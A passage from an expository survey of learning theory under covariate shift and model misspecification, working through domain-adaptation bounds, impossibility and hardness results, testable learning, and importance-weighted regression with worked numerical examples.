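Ge and colleagues consider a case where the source inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, and the target is the same sphere moved a distance $r$ perpendicular to the true coefficient vector. The shift doesn't change the outcome probabilities, because the outcome doesn't depend on the input in that direction, but the trace still grows in proportion to $d+r^2$. The analyst doesn't know that the direction is irrelevant and has to estimate its coefficient. The estimate is close to zero but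 not exactly zero, and the shift multiplies that error by $r$.

These guarantees begin only above certain sample sizes, which a shift can raise a great deal. For the Gaussian linear model, the threshold is proportional to

$$d\left(1+\frac{\|\alpha\|^2d+\sigma^2d}{\|\alpha\|^2+\sigma^2d}\right)^2,$$

which is 40 with ten standard inputs and no shift, and about 710 with a mean shift of length 5. Both figures still need multiplying by an unspecified constant and a logarithm. The logistic threshold is proportional to $d^4(1+r^6)$, or about 156 million for $d=10$ and $r=5$. Ge and colleagues concede that it may be larger than necessary, since it comes from a general argument that covers many models. Such a figure says little about how much data logistic regression needs in practice, but it does mean that the theorem gives no assurance for a moderate sample and a large shift.

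The upper bound also requires the first and second derivatives of the training loss to be close to their expected values, the third derivative to be bounded, and the training loss to have a single minimum. The lower bound requires the Fisher information to be positive definite and to change smoothly with the parameter. Linear and logistic regression meet these conditions in the examples above.

The training loss does not always need a single minimum. In phase retrieval, the outcome is $(x^\top\theta^*)^2$ plus noise, so $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$ give identical predictions and the training loss has two minima. Ge and colleagues obtain the same error rate as for logistic regression, but with a threshold proportional to $d^8(1+r^8)$. They leave covariate shift without these regularity conditions to future work.

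### Predicting beyond the source inputs

When the line is correct, the trace also measures how much less precise predictions of income become for workers with more schooling than anyone in the first town. If everyone in the second town were at $x=2$, on a scale where the first town stops at 1, the trace would be 28, or 14 times its value without a shift. The trace is large but finite, so with enough records from the first town, the analyst could estimate mean income at $x=2$ as precisely as needed.

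All of this relies on the relation staying linear between 1 and 2, which records from the first town cannot confirm. *TILT* (2026) includes an experiment that deliberately uses a linear model class when the true relation is a cubic with a localised wiggle. The experimenters chose this relation so that plain source training would extrapolate poorly into the target region.

With a more flexible class, the analyst doesn't have to assume a straight line but can no longer extrapolate. Suppose the analyst assumes only that mean income changes by at most $L$ for each unit of schooling. Then even if the curve is known perfectly from 0 to 1, mean income at $x=2$ could be anywhere within $L$ of its value at $x=1$. The class contains the true relation, but also many other functions that agree with it throughout the first town.

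The problem is milder where the source has few inputs rather than none. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, measures it by averaging $p_S(x)^{-\gamma}$ over the target distribution, where $p_S$ is the source density. The average is large when many target inputs fall where $p_S$ is low, and it may become infinite as $\gamma$ grows. If it is finite only for $\gamma$ below some value $\gamma^*$, the guaranteed error from source data alone falls at a rate of about $n^{-\gamma^*}$, or at the usual rate for the class if that is slower.

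For example, let the inputs run from 1 upwards, with density proportional to $x^{-6}$ in the source and $x^{-4}$ in the target. For functions of one input with bounded steepness, the usual rate is $n^{-2/3}$. Here $\gamma^*=1/2$, so the guaranteed rate slows to about $n^{-1/2}$, and halving the error takes four times as much data instead of 2.8 times. For a correct straight line, the trace rises from 2 to 8.8, so the analyst needs 4.4 times as much data as without the shift. Halving the error still takes only twice as much data, so this multiple stays the same at every level of accuracy, whereas for the flexible class it grows as the required accuracy increases.

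*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives conditions under which empirical risk minimisation (ERM) succeeds even when the form of $E[y\mid x]$ is unknown. They apply to problems where $E[y\mid x]$ is the same in every environment, as when annotators label images of cows by the same procedure wherever the photographs were taken. ERM then recovers $E[y\mid x]$ and generalises if the environments share the same support (the set of inputs that can occur) and both the amount of data and the model's capacity tend to infinity. If a model for such a problem recognises cows by the grass behind them and fails on photographs taken at the beach, at least one of these three conditions must be false.

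A model with unlimited capacity can do without a correct parametric form, but it requires the input distributions to share support. Arjovsky notes that if the supports are disjoint, a linear assumption still lets us estimate the relation on one part of the input space and use it on another. As an example of limited capacity, the thesis uses a linear model for a quadratic relation, where the only linear solution that stays the same across environments ignores the input.

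Finite data are sometimes enough for ERM to find $f^*$. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) consider a finite class that contains $f^*$, with a bounded loss and environments that all cover the whole input space. If the loss is at most 1 and the class has 1,000 members, about 8,500 examples are enough for ERM to come within 0.1 of the lowest training risk with 95% probability. With enough data to separate the risks of any two members, ERM returns $f^*$, which is the best predictor in every environment.

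One experiment on classifying coloured images of handwritten digits compared ERM with invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features on which one predictor is best in all training environments. The digit alone determined the label, but the colour matched the label in 90% and 80% of cases in the two training environments and in only 10% of test cases. The two methods performed similarly, as the theory predicts when the relation between image and label stays the same. In other versions of the task, where that relation changed between environments, ERM did worse.

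### Whether large models are approximately well-specified

Analysts seldom know that a linear or logistic model is correct. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning systems, presented a well-specified model family as an alternative to importance weighting for making systems robust to new inputs. It noted that models are often misspecified in practice, but suggested that very expressive families, such as large neural networks, might overcome this limitation.

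It also explained why an expressive model class might not be enough. Even if the class consists of all computer programs, a finite amount of data only allows learning among programs up to a certain length. If the shortest program that describes the true relation is longer than that, the learner is still using a misspecified class. The paper also warned that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption without outcomes from the target, so a system could fail silently.

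Importance weighting remains a standard remedy for covariate shift. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) discusses it alongside training for the worst distribution in a specified set. Ge and colleagues argue that weighting should not always be the first choice. They consider the well-specified case increasingly relevant because modern models have so many parameters that they are "approximately" well-specified.

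This is plausible as far as misfit is concerned, since adding one squared term removed the problem in the $x^2$ example and a large network can represent far more complicated relations. But Ge and colleagues offer the claim as motivation and do not test it, and their theorem assumes the model is exactly correct.

Whether an approximation is good enough depends on the sample size. In the example of the line fitted to $x^2$, suppose that individual incomes vary around the curve with variance 0.1, slightly more than the variance of mean income. Sampling error then adds about $0.2/n$ to the risk in the second town, and fitting the line to the wrong town adds $1/450$. The two are equal at about 90 records. With 20 records, the analyst could reasonably treat the line as correct, but with 9,000, misspecification accounts for about 99% of the excess risk. Developers usually train large models on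 large datasets, so those models need a closer approximation for misspecification to be negligible.

It also has to be good on the target. The misfit of the line $x-1/6$, for example, is five times as large for workers at the top of the range as for the first town as a whole. *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a bound for neural networks trained with weighted least squares. The bound includes a sampling error, which shrinks with more data, and three times the smallest average squared distance between $f^*$ and any network in the class, measured on the target inputs. More data do not reduce this distance. A larger network can reduce it but also increases the sampling error. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the understanding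 of how covariate shift and misspecification interact as fairly immature.

The theorem may also not apply to large models, even when they are correctly specified. The sample size it requires grows with the number of parameters, and for logistic regression it grows as the fourth power of that number. A network with more parameters than training examples typically has many parameter settings that fit the data perfectly, so the training loss has no single minimum and is flat in some directions.

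The data then do not determine which of these parameter settings training will return. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes this as underspecification, where many models reach a low loss on the training data and on fresh data from the same source, yet some perform poorly elsewhere. Arjovsky suspects that this is the main reason large image classifiers rely on misleading cues. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, tends to select a simple solution among those with zero training error, and the texture of grass is simpler to recognise than the shape of a cow. Only the shape predicts the label perfectly, so unlimited data covering both environments would correct the mistake.

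Extra parameters can make predictions worse under covariate shift even when the true relation is linear. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) studies models with more coefficients than examples, fitted by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The source inputs vary strongly in a few directions and only slightly in many others. If the target inputs also vary little in those minor directions, ridge regression does about as well as it would without a shift. If they vary a lot there, its error in some cases falls no faster than $1/\sqrt n$. The error of a regression that uses only the major directions still falls as $1/n$, provided the true relation depends mainly on them. Plain training can also be suboptimal in some kernel classes, which have infinitely many dimensions, even when they contain $f^*$.

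## A threshold classifier that cannot fit both domains

In classification, a gradual shift in the input distribution can change the best rule abruptly, whereas the best line through a curve changes gradually. Let the input $x$ lie between 0 and 1, and let the label be 1 exactly when $x$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, as for a drug that works only at moderate doses. The source and target domains share this labelling, and there is no noise. The model class contains the threshold rules "predict 1 when $x \ge t$" and the rule "always predict 0". No rule in the class can switch back to 0 at 2/3, so the class is misspecified.

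The source puts 90% of its inputs uniformly on the left half of the range and 10% uniformly on the right half. The target reverses these shares. The ratio of target density to source density is therefore 1/9 on the left and 9 on the right, and the source density is positive wherever the target density is. The loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, so a rule's risk is its error rate.

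| Rule | Source error | Target error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t=0$ (always 1) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| $t=1/3$ | 0.067 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| $t=1/2$ | 0.367 | 0.633 | 1.000 |
| $t=2/3$ | 0.400 | 0.933 | 1.333 |
| always 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

The best rule on the source is $t=1/3$, which is wrong only above 2/3, where the source has few inputs. The target has 60% of its inputs there, so the same rule has a 60% error rate on the target, worse than a coin flip. The best rule on the target is "always 0". With unlimited source data, the analyst would still choose $t=1/3$, which has an excess risk of 0.267 on the target.

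Let $q$ be the share of inputs in the left half. The error of $t=1/3$ is $2(1-q)/3$, while the error of "always 0" is 1/3 for every $q$. The best rule therefore jumps from "always 0" to $t=1/3$ as $q$ rises past one half, and no threshold in between is ever the best. The excess risk of using the wrong rule still changes smoothly. For a target with $q$ below one half, the excess risk of $t=1/3$ is $(1-2q)/3$, which is 0.007 at $q=0.49$ and 0.267 at $q=0.1$.

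Adding a second endpoint would solve the problem, because rules of the form "predict 1 between $a$ and $b$" include the true labelling. An analyst who kept the thresholds but knew the density ratio could use importance weighting to reach "always 0". The results below mostly concern unsupervised domain adaptation, where the learner has only labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs.

### The joint error and the domain-adaptation bound

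The joint error, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single rule achieves:

$$\lambda=\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\big[R_S(f)+R_T(f)\big].$$

In the example, the lowest sum of source and target error that a single rule can achieve is 2/3, and both $t=1/3$ and "always 0" achieve it. Of this total, 0.067 is the lowest possible source error and 0.333 is the lowest possible target error. The remaining 0.267 arises because one rule has to serve both domains. This remainder equals the excess target risk of the best source rule here, and in general it is never larger than that.

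Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use $\lambda$ to bound the target error of every rule $h$ in the class:

$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+D+\lambda.$$

Here $D$ is a distance between the two input distributions. Any two rules in the class disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and $D$ is the largest difference between those two shares over all pairs of rules. Two threshold rules disagree on an interval. In the example, the interval that covers the left half gives the largest difference, so $D$ is 0.8.

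The proof takes three steps. Let $f$ be the rule that achieves $\lambda$.

1. If $h$ is wrong on a target input, then either $f$ is wrong there or the two rules disagree, so $R_T(h)$ is at most $R_T(f)$ plus the target share on which they disagree.
2. That share is at most the source share on which they disagree, plus $D$.
3. Where $h$ and $f$ disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong, so the source share is at most $R_S(h)+R_S(f)$.

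Adding these up gives the bound, with $R_S(f)+R_T(f)=\lambda$.

A learner can estimate $D$ from unlabelled inputs if the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. The class of thresholds has VC dimension 1, because no threshold rule can predict 1 on the smaller of two inputs and 0 on the larger.

For the rule $t=1/3$, the bound is $0.067+0.8+0.667=1.53$, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is informative only when all three terms are small. Ben-David and colleagues write that when $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in the class does well in both domains, so training on the source cannot be expected to produce a good target classifier.

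Misspecification enters the bound through $\lambda$. If source and target share a noiseless labelling and the class contains it, $\lambda$ is zero. If the class does not contain it, $\lambda$ is positive unless some rule makes its mistakes only where neither distribution has inputs. Label noise also increases $\lambda$. If 10% of labels were flipped at random in both domains, $\lambda$ would be 0.2 even for a well-specified class. A large $\lambda$ does not always mean that the shift is harmful; for example, a class whose only rule is bad has a large $\lambda$ but no excess risk.

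### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal the joint error

The target error in $\lambda$ depends on target labels, which the learner does not have. Suppose that target inputs above 2/3 had the label 1, while source inputs there kept the label 0. The rule $t=1/3$ would then make no mistakes on the target, and $\lambda$ would fall from 0.667 to 0.067. The learner would still see the same labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, says that a learner cannot generally estimate $\lambda$ without target labels.

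The covariate shift assumption rules out this second case, because source inputs above 2/3 have the label 0 and must have the same label in the target. With enough source examples from that region and a known density ratio, the analyst could estimate the target error of every rule, and so estimate $\lambda$. The assumption therefore helps in this example, but how much it helps in general depends on how well the source covers the target and how much data the learner needs to use the overlap.

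### Impossibility without overlap

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies three assumptions: covariate shift, a small $D$ and a small $\lambda$. The bound shows that ordinary source training succeeds when $D$ and $\lambda$ are both small. The paper proves that covariate shift cannot replace either of these two assumptions.

An example with 200 points in a row shows that $\lambda$ has to be small. The source occupies the odd-numbered points and the target the even-numbered ones. Every interval contains nearly the same share of each distribution, so $D$ is 0.01. Let the source labels all be 0 and the target labels be either all 0 or all 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases because the domains share no inputs, as in Ben-David's earlier example. The learner receives the same data in both cases and so produces the same classifier, whose two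 possible target errors add to 1. For any learner and any sample sizes, one of the two labellings therefore gives a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. If the target labels are all 1, $\lambda$ is at least 0.99.

A similar construction shows that $D$ has to be small. The source is spread over the whole range, and the target lies in the top tenth. Source inputs between 0.7 and 0.9 have label 0, and the rest have label 1. Each rule predicts 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. Within the top tenth, source and target again occupy alternate points, and the target labels are again all 0 or all 1. If they are all 1, "always 1" is wrong on 20% of the source and none of the target. If they are all 0, a threshold at 0.7 is wrong on 10% of the source and none of the target. So $\lambda$ is at most 0.2, and narrower intervals make it arbitrarily small, but the learner cannot tell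 which rule to use.

Ben-David and colleagues use the same layout to show that reweighting the source to resemble the target can be harmful. Unweighted training sets the threshold at 0.7. Weighted training uses only the top tenth, where source labels are 1, and produces "always 1". If the target labels are 1, weighting reduces the target error from 1 to 0, and if they are 0, weighting raises it from 0 to 1. The second case violates covariate shift when source and target share the inputs in the top tenth. Placing them on alternate points restores the assumption but gives the learner no more information. In the second case, weighting also raises $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1, because the reweighted source and the target now have opposite labels everywhere. Stavropoulos gives this as a general objection to methods that choose weights to reduce the distance between the distributions, since they can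 increase $\lambda$ by any amount and the learner cannot detect the increase.

Ben-David and colleagues address the objection that failure is to be expected because these targets lie where the source has no inputs. They argue that giving every missing point a very small probability would not change the phenomenon. This holds at any fixed sample size if the probabilities are small enough for the sample to miss those points. But the density ratio is then enormous, and a learner with unlimited source data would eventually see the labels it needs. The theorems therefore do not cover cases like the threshold example, where the ratio is at most 9.

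### Hardness with a bounded density ratio

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) proves that domain adaptation can remain hard when the source covers the target well. The proof assumes covariate shift, a density ratio of at most 2, and a class with only two rules, "always 0" and "always 1", one of which makes no mistakes on the target. A single labelled target example would identify that rule. The distance $D$ is zero because the two rules disagree on every input in both domains.

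Urner (2013) describes the construction in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*. The source is uniform over $n$ points, half labeled 1 and half labeled 0. The target is uniform over one of these halves, but the learner does not know which points belong to which half. Source examples show only a point's label, and target examples show only that a point belongs to the target, so the learner needs a point that appears in both samples to tell which half is the target. By the birthday paradox calculation, a shared point is unlikely until the samples contain around $\sqrt n$ points. Without one, the data look the same whichever half is the target, and the learner can only guess.

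Suppose the learner must keep its target error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\varepsilon+\delta$ is at most 1/4. Then the two samples together need at least about $\sqrt{0.69\,n}$ examples, where $n$ is the number of possible inputs. With 40 yes-or-no features, $n$ is about 1.1 trillion, so the learner needs at least about 870,000 examples to choose between two constant predictions.

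A learner who knew the density ratio at every point could get the target's label from any source example with a positive ratio, so it would not need a coincidence. Urner concludes that estimating the ratio well enough must take samples of this size. The ratio is easy to estimate in the schooling example only because there are few levels of schooling and each occurs many times in both towns.

This result also depends on misspecification. Each of the two rules is wrong on half of the source, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. In the slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (2012), Ben-David notes that under covariate shift the target error of any classifier is at most its source error multiplied by the greatest density ratio. The learner therefore needs no target data if the ratio is bounded and source training can bring the source error close to zero. A misspecified class puts a floor under the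 source error, and the ratio multiplies that floor. In the threshold example this gives $9\times0.067=0.6$, which is exactly the target error of $t=1/3$ because all its mistakes fall where the ratio is 9. A richer class could remove this floor, but one that contained every way of splitting $n$ points into two halves would need a great deal of source data to learn.

The hardness result also allows labels to vary arbitrarily from point to point. Urner extends it to inputs in a $d$-dimensional cube where points with different labels are at least $1/L$ apart. The minimum number of examples is then about $\sqrt{0.69\,(L+1)^d}$. This is about 49,000 for $L=2$ in 20 dimensions, but less than 3 for $L=10$ in one dimension. The difficulty is therefore serious mainly in high dimensions.

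Unlabelled target data can replace most of the labelled data. One of Urner's algorithms discards every source example whose input does not occur in the target sample, then trains on the rest. The number of labelled examples it needs no longer depends on the size of the domain, but the guarantee requires a very large unlabelled sample, about 340 million points for a million possible inputs with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both 0.1.

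Sometimes no amount of source data is enough on its own. Urner takes three points in a row, labelled 1, 0 and 1, each with a third of the source. The class consists of halfspaces, which predict 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, so it cannot fit all three points. The target contains the middle point and one of the end points in equal shares, so the ratio of target to source density never exceeds 1.5. For each of the two possible targets, some halfspace fits perfectly, but every halfspace has an error of at least 1/2 on at least one of them. The source data don't show which end point the target contains, but a few unlabelled target inputs would.

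An analyst who needs a classifier from a restricted class, perhaps because it is easy to interpret, can train in two stages. Urner suggests first labeling the target inputs with a flexible method, for example by giving each one the label of its nearest source example, and then fitting the restricted class to those labeled inputs. In the threshold example, with a reasonably large source sample, the first stage would mislabel only inputs near 1/3 and 2/3, and the second would produce "always 0". The method works when nearby inputs usually have the same label and the source has examples near most target inputs.

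### Testable learning with distribution shift

An analyst may want to know whether a source-trained classifier is safe to use on a particular target. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) defines a learner for this problem. It receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and either rejects or returns a classifier. If it returns one, the classifier must have low target error with high probability. The learner must also return a classifier with high probability when the source and target input distributions are identical. When they differ, it may reject even if the shift is harmless.

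The motivation is largely computational. Klivans and colleagues report that all known algorithms for computing distances such as $D$ take exponential time, even for halfspaces. One of their tests instead compares moments, which are averages of products of the inputs, up to some degree. If the target's moments differ noticeably from the source's, the learner rejects. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the source labels and predicts with the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if enough moments match, its average is nearly the same in both domains. The method applies to classes in which each rule lies between two polynomials that are close on average. In the threshold example, the mean input is 0.3 in the source and 0.7 in the target, so the test would reject based on the first moment.

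For halfspaces with $d$-dimensional Gaussian source inputs, the running time is about $d^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ if one halfspace fits both domains perfectly, and about $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ without that assumption. For convex sets, any learner that handles covariate shift needs time exponential in $d$, whereas learning without a shift takes time exponential in roughly $\sqrt d$.

When the learner accepts, the target error it certifies depends on $\lambda$. If some rule in the class makes no mistakes in either domain, the certified error is $\varepsilon$, which the analyst chooses. Otherwise it is a constant multiple of $\lambda$, plus $\varepsilon$. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner of this kind can avoid an error proportional to $\lambda$. For example, suppose the input distributions are identical and all source labels are 0, but an unknown 10% of target inputs have the label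 1. The learner has to accept, and it cannot tell from its data which inputs have changed labels. The test can check how the inputs have shifted, but the analyst needs another reason to believe that $\lambda$ is small.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) later tried to make the test less all-or-nothing by discarding only some of the target inputs. In each round, the procedure looks for a region where the share of target inputs exceeds a chosen multiple of the share of source inputs by at least a margin $\Delta$, and discards the target inputs there. Each round removes at least a fraction $\Delta$ of the original target sample, so a margin of 0.01 allows at most 100 rounds. Discarding inputs reduces coverage, and the loss can be large. In the threshold example, the right half contains 90% of target inputs and 10% of source inputs, so a filter that tolerated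 a factor of 2 could discard most of the target.

Stavropoulos instead improves the certified error. The standard guarantee, in its sharper form, is $\lambda$ plus the lowest source error in the class plus $\varepsilon$. The new one removes the middle term. It relies on a quantity called the shift multiaccuracy error, defined for a classifier $h$ as

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\big[P_T(h\ne f)-R_S(f)\big],$$

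where $P_T(h\ne f)$ is the share of target inputs on which $h$ and $f$ disagree. The learner can estimate both terms without target labels. Taking $f$ to be the rule that achieves $\lambda$ shows that the target error of $h$ is at most this quantity plus $\lambda$.

In the threshold example, the shift multiaccuracy error is 0.6 for $t=1/3$ and 0.867 for "always 0", so it is lower for the rule that is worse on the target. This happens because the guarantee holds for every labelling of the target and does not use the covariate shift assumption. If target inputs above 2/3 had the label 1, the source data and the target inputs would be unchanged, but $t=1/3$ would be the right choice.

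## Weighted regression with limited data

An importance-weighted fit converges to the best predictor in the class for the target distribution as data accumulate, but weighting can make the fit noisier when the sample is limited. An unweighted fit avoids this extra noise but has an error that more data won't remove, so which fit is better depends on the sample size.

### A line fitted to a cubic

The standard example comes from Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. It fits a straight line to outcomes that vary around the true relation $f^*(x)=-x+x^3$ with a standard deviation of 0.3. The inputs are normal, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 in the source distribution and mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3 in the target distribution.

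The curve falls between about $-0.58$ and $0.58$ and rises on either side. About 95% of target inputs lie on the falling stretch, but 44% of source inputs lie to the right of it. Solving the normal equations for each distribution gives

$$f_S(x)=0.5x-0.25,\qquad f_T(x)=-0.73x,$$

so the two best lines slope in opposite directions. The source line has an excess risk of 0.199 on the target, more than twice the noise variance of 0.09.

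Huang, Smola and colleagues reran the experiment 100 times in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, each time with 100 source points and 100 target points. The unweighted line predicted the target outcomes very poorly. They also fitted lines with three sets of weights: the true density ratio, weights chosen by Shimodaira's method, and weights from a new method that estimates the ratio from the inputs. The new method had the lowest average error of the three, lower even than the true ratio.

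### Weighted likelihood and its variance

Weighted maximum likelihood chooses the parameter that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\log p(y_i\mid x_i;\theta).$$

For a line with normal noise of constant variance, this is weighted least squares. Survey statisticians know the method as pseudo-maximum likelihood.

The method is consistent for the target's best-in-class predictor, meaning that the estimate converges to it, even if the model is misspecified. By the importance-weighting identity, the weighted average log-likelihood of each $\theta$ converges to its expected log-likelihood on the target. If this convergence is uniform over $\theta$ and the target has a single best $\theta$, the maximiser converges to that $\theta$.

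Weighting has a cost because an example with a weight of 3 contributes three times its own noise to the fit, and so nine times the variance. The effective sample size expresses this cost as a number of equally weighted examples:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}\approx\frac{n}{E_S[w(x)^2]}.$$

The weights average 1 over the source, so $E_S[w^2]$ equals 1 plus their variance. Unequal weights therefore always reduce the effective sample size. In Shimodaira's experiment, the effective sample size is about $0.42n$, so a weighted average of 100 source examples is about as precise as an equally weighted average of 42.

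Weighting can work well for one pair of source and target distributions but fail when they are swapped. In that experiment, swapping them would make the wider distribution the target. Rare source examples in the tails would then get enormous weights, and $E_S[w^2]$ would be infinite.

When the model is misspecified, the fitted line also varies with which inputs are sampled. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the large-sample variance that includes both this variation and the variation due to noise. For the cubic, the formula gives an average squared sampling error on the target of about $2.27/n$ without weights and $0.40/n$ with them. Weighting raises the part due to noise from $0.21/n$ to $0.38/n$, but a line fits the cubic so badly over the source inputs that the unweighted fit varies more overall. With 100 examples, the excess risk on the target is about 0.22 without weights and 0.004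 with them.

Ge and colleagues prove a finite-sample bound for weighted likelihood. Let $\ell$ be the log loss at the best parameter for the target, $\theta_T$, and define

$$G=E_S\big[w(x)^2\,\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^\top\big],\qquad H=E_T\big[\nabla^2\ell\big].$$

$G$ measures how much the weighted slope of the loss varies between examples, and $H$ measures how steeply the target loss rises around $\theta_T$. Once $n$ passes a threshold, then with probability at least $1-3\delta$,

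$$R_T(\hat\theta)-R_T(\theta_T)\le c\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(GH^{-1})\log(d/\delta)}{n}.$$

The class may be misspecified, but the density ratio must stay below some constant $W$ everywhere, and the threshold for $n$ grows as a power of $W$. The ratio never exceeds 3.64 in the cubic experiment, but it is unbounded in the Gaussian regression with a mean shift of length 5. In that regression $E_S[w^2]$ is $e^{25}$, so the large-sample formula gives about one effective example per 72 billion source examples.

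Ge and colleagues prove a much narrower optimality result for weighting than for unweighted likelihood in a well-specified class. They show that for at least one combination of source, target, model class and set of possible true relations, no method improves on the rate for weighting by more than a constant factor. Their proof constructs such a combination, and they describe the choice as meticulous. Another method could therefore do better than weighting on an ordinary misspecified problem.

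### The sample size at which weighting pays

Weighting is harder to justify in the schooling example, because the permanent error it would remove is small. Mean income is $x^2$, the source density is uniform on 0 to 1, and the target density is $2x$. Individual incomes vary around the mean with variance $s^2$. Without weights, noise adds about $2s^2/n$ to the target risk, and fitting to the source town instead of the target town adds a permanent $1/450$.

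With weights the permanent term disappears. The noise term has one part for the height of the line at the target's mean schooling, $2/3$, and one for its slope:

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\left(E_T[w(x)]+\frac{E_T\big[w(x)(x-2/3)^2\big]}{1/18}\right)=\frac{s^2}{n}\left(\frac43+\frac{16}{15}\right)=\frac{2.4\,s^2}{n}.$$

Weighting is better when the extra noise, $0.4s^2/n$, is less than $1/450$, which means

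$$n>180\,s^2.$$

If $s^2$ is 0.1, weighting helps beyond about 18 records. If $s^2$ is 1, so that schooling explains only about 8% of the variation in income, weighting helps beyond about 180. These figures leave out the variance due to misfit. Including it would lower the crossing point by about three records.

The effective sample size is $0.75n$, since $E_S[w^2]=4/3$. This figure is exact for a weighted average but only approximate for a fitted line. Here the weighted line is as precise as an ordinary line fitted to $0.83n$ records from the second town. For the narrower targets $5x^4$ and $11x^{10}$, the effective sample size drops to $0.36n$ and $0.17n$. The unweighted line also does worst on these targets, so a narrower target increases both the benefit of weighting and the precision lost to it.

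### Raising the weights to a power

An analyst can compromise by replacing $w(x)$ with $w(x)^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the unweighted fit, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the fully weighted one. With $\lambda$ in between, the fit is less noisy than with full weights but converges to the wrong line.

In the schooling example, taking the square root of the weights removes 80% of the permanent error, reducing it from 0.0022 to 0.00045. The noise term rises only from $2s^2/n$ to $2.13s^2/n$. With $s^2=1$, the excess risk in thousandths is:

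| Records | Unweighted | Square root of weights | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42.2 | 43.1 | 48.0 |
| 180 | 13.3 | 12.3 | 13.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Square-root weights beat both unweighted and fully weighted regression between about $75s^2$ and $600s^2$ records, though at 180 records the gain is under a tenth. In the cubic experiment, they remove more than 98% of the permanent error, and full weights do better starting at only about two dozen examples.

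The best exponent depends on the noise and the misfit, neither of which the analyst knows. Shimodaira chose it with an information criterion, which estimates the loss on new data from the loss on the training data. The criterion starts with the training loss of each candidate line, weighted by the full density ratio. This loss is too low because the line was fitted to the same examples, so the criterion adds a correction. For squared error in the schooling example, the correction is about $4s^2/n$ for the unweighted line and $4.8s^2/n$ for the fully weighted one. The criterion therefore favors heavier weights only when they reduce the weighted training loss by more than they increase the correction.

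### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Cross-validation is a more general way to choose the exponent. It holds out part of the training data, fits the model to the rest, measures the error on the held-out part, then repeats this with other parts. Under covariate shift, this estimates the error on the source. That favours an exponent near 0, because the unweighted fit is designed to minimise error on the source.

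*Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) corrects this by multiplying each held-out loss by the density ratio. If the analyst holds out one example at a time, the fitted model doesn't depend on the held-out example, so the importance-weighting identity applies as it would to any fixed predictor. The expected weighted loss therefore equals the expected target risk of a model trained on $n-1$ examples. This holds for any loss, model and training method, whereas the earlier criteria covered only some of these and did not apply to classification.

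In one experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues, the true relation is the sinc function, a damped wave, and the model is a line. The 150 source inputs are centred on 1 with standard deviation 0.5, and the target inputs on 2 with standard deviation 0.25. Over 1,000 repetitions, choosing the exponent on the weights by weighted cross-validation gave an average squared error of 0.077 on the target, compared with 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation. The best exponent for each sample would have given 0.069, of which 0.0625 is noise. The shift is so severe that the effective sample size under full weights is only about 10, which helps explain why an exponent of 0.5 did well in the sample they plotted.

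They also tested the method on brain-computer interfaces, which classify a person's intended movement from electrical activity at the scalp. These signals change between recording sessions. In 14 datasets from five people, weighted cross-validation led to a more accurate classifier than no weighting in five cases and a less accurate classifier in one. It beat ordinary cross-validation in three cases and never did worse. The largest improvement over no weighting was a drop in the error rate from 22.5% to 17.5%, measured on only 30 test samples. The experiment doesn't establish that the relation between signal and intention stayed the same from one session to the next.

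An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. When the effective sample size is small, a few heavily weighted examples may dominate both the fit and the validation error, so the procedure may select a poor exponent. Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not guarantee a good choice.

### Estimating the density ratio from unlabelled data

All of these methods need the density ratio, which the analyst usually has to estimate from source inputs and unlabelled target inputs. According to *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, the obvious approach of estimating the two densities separately and dividing tends to perform poorly because estimating a density is itself hard. Division makes this worse because a slight error in the source density produces a large error in the ratio where that density is small.

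Least-squares importance fitting estimates the ratio directly. It looks for the function $r$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12E_S[r(x)^2]-E_T[r(x)],$$

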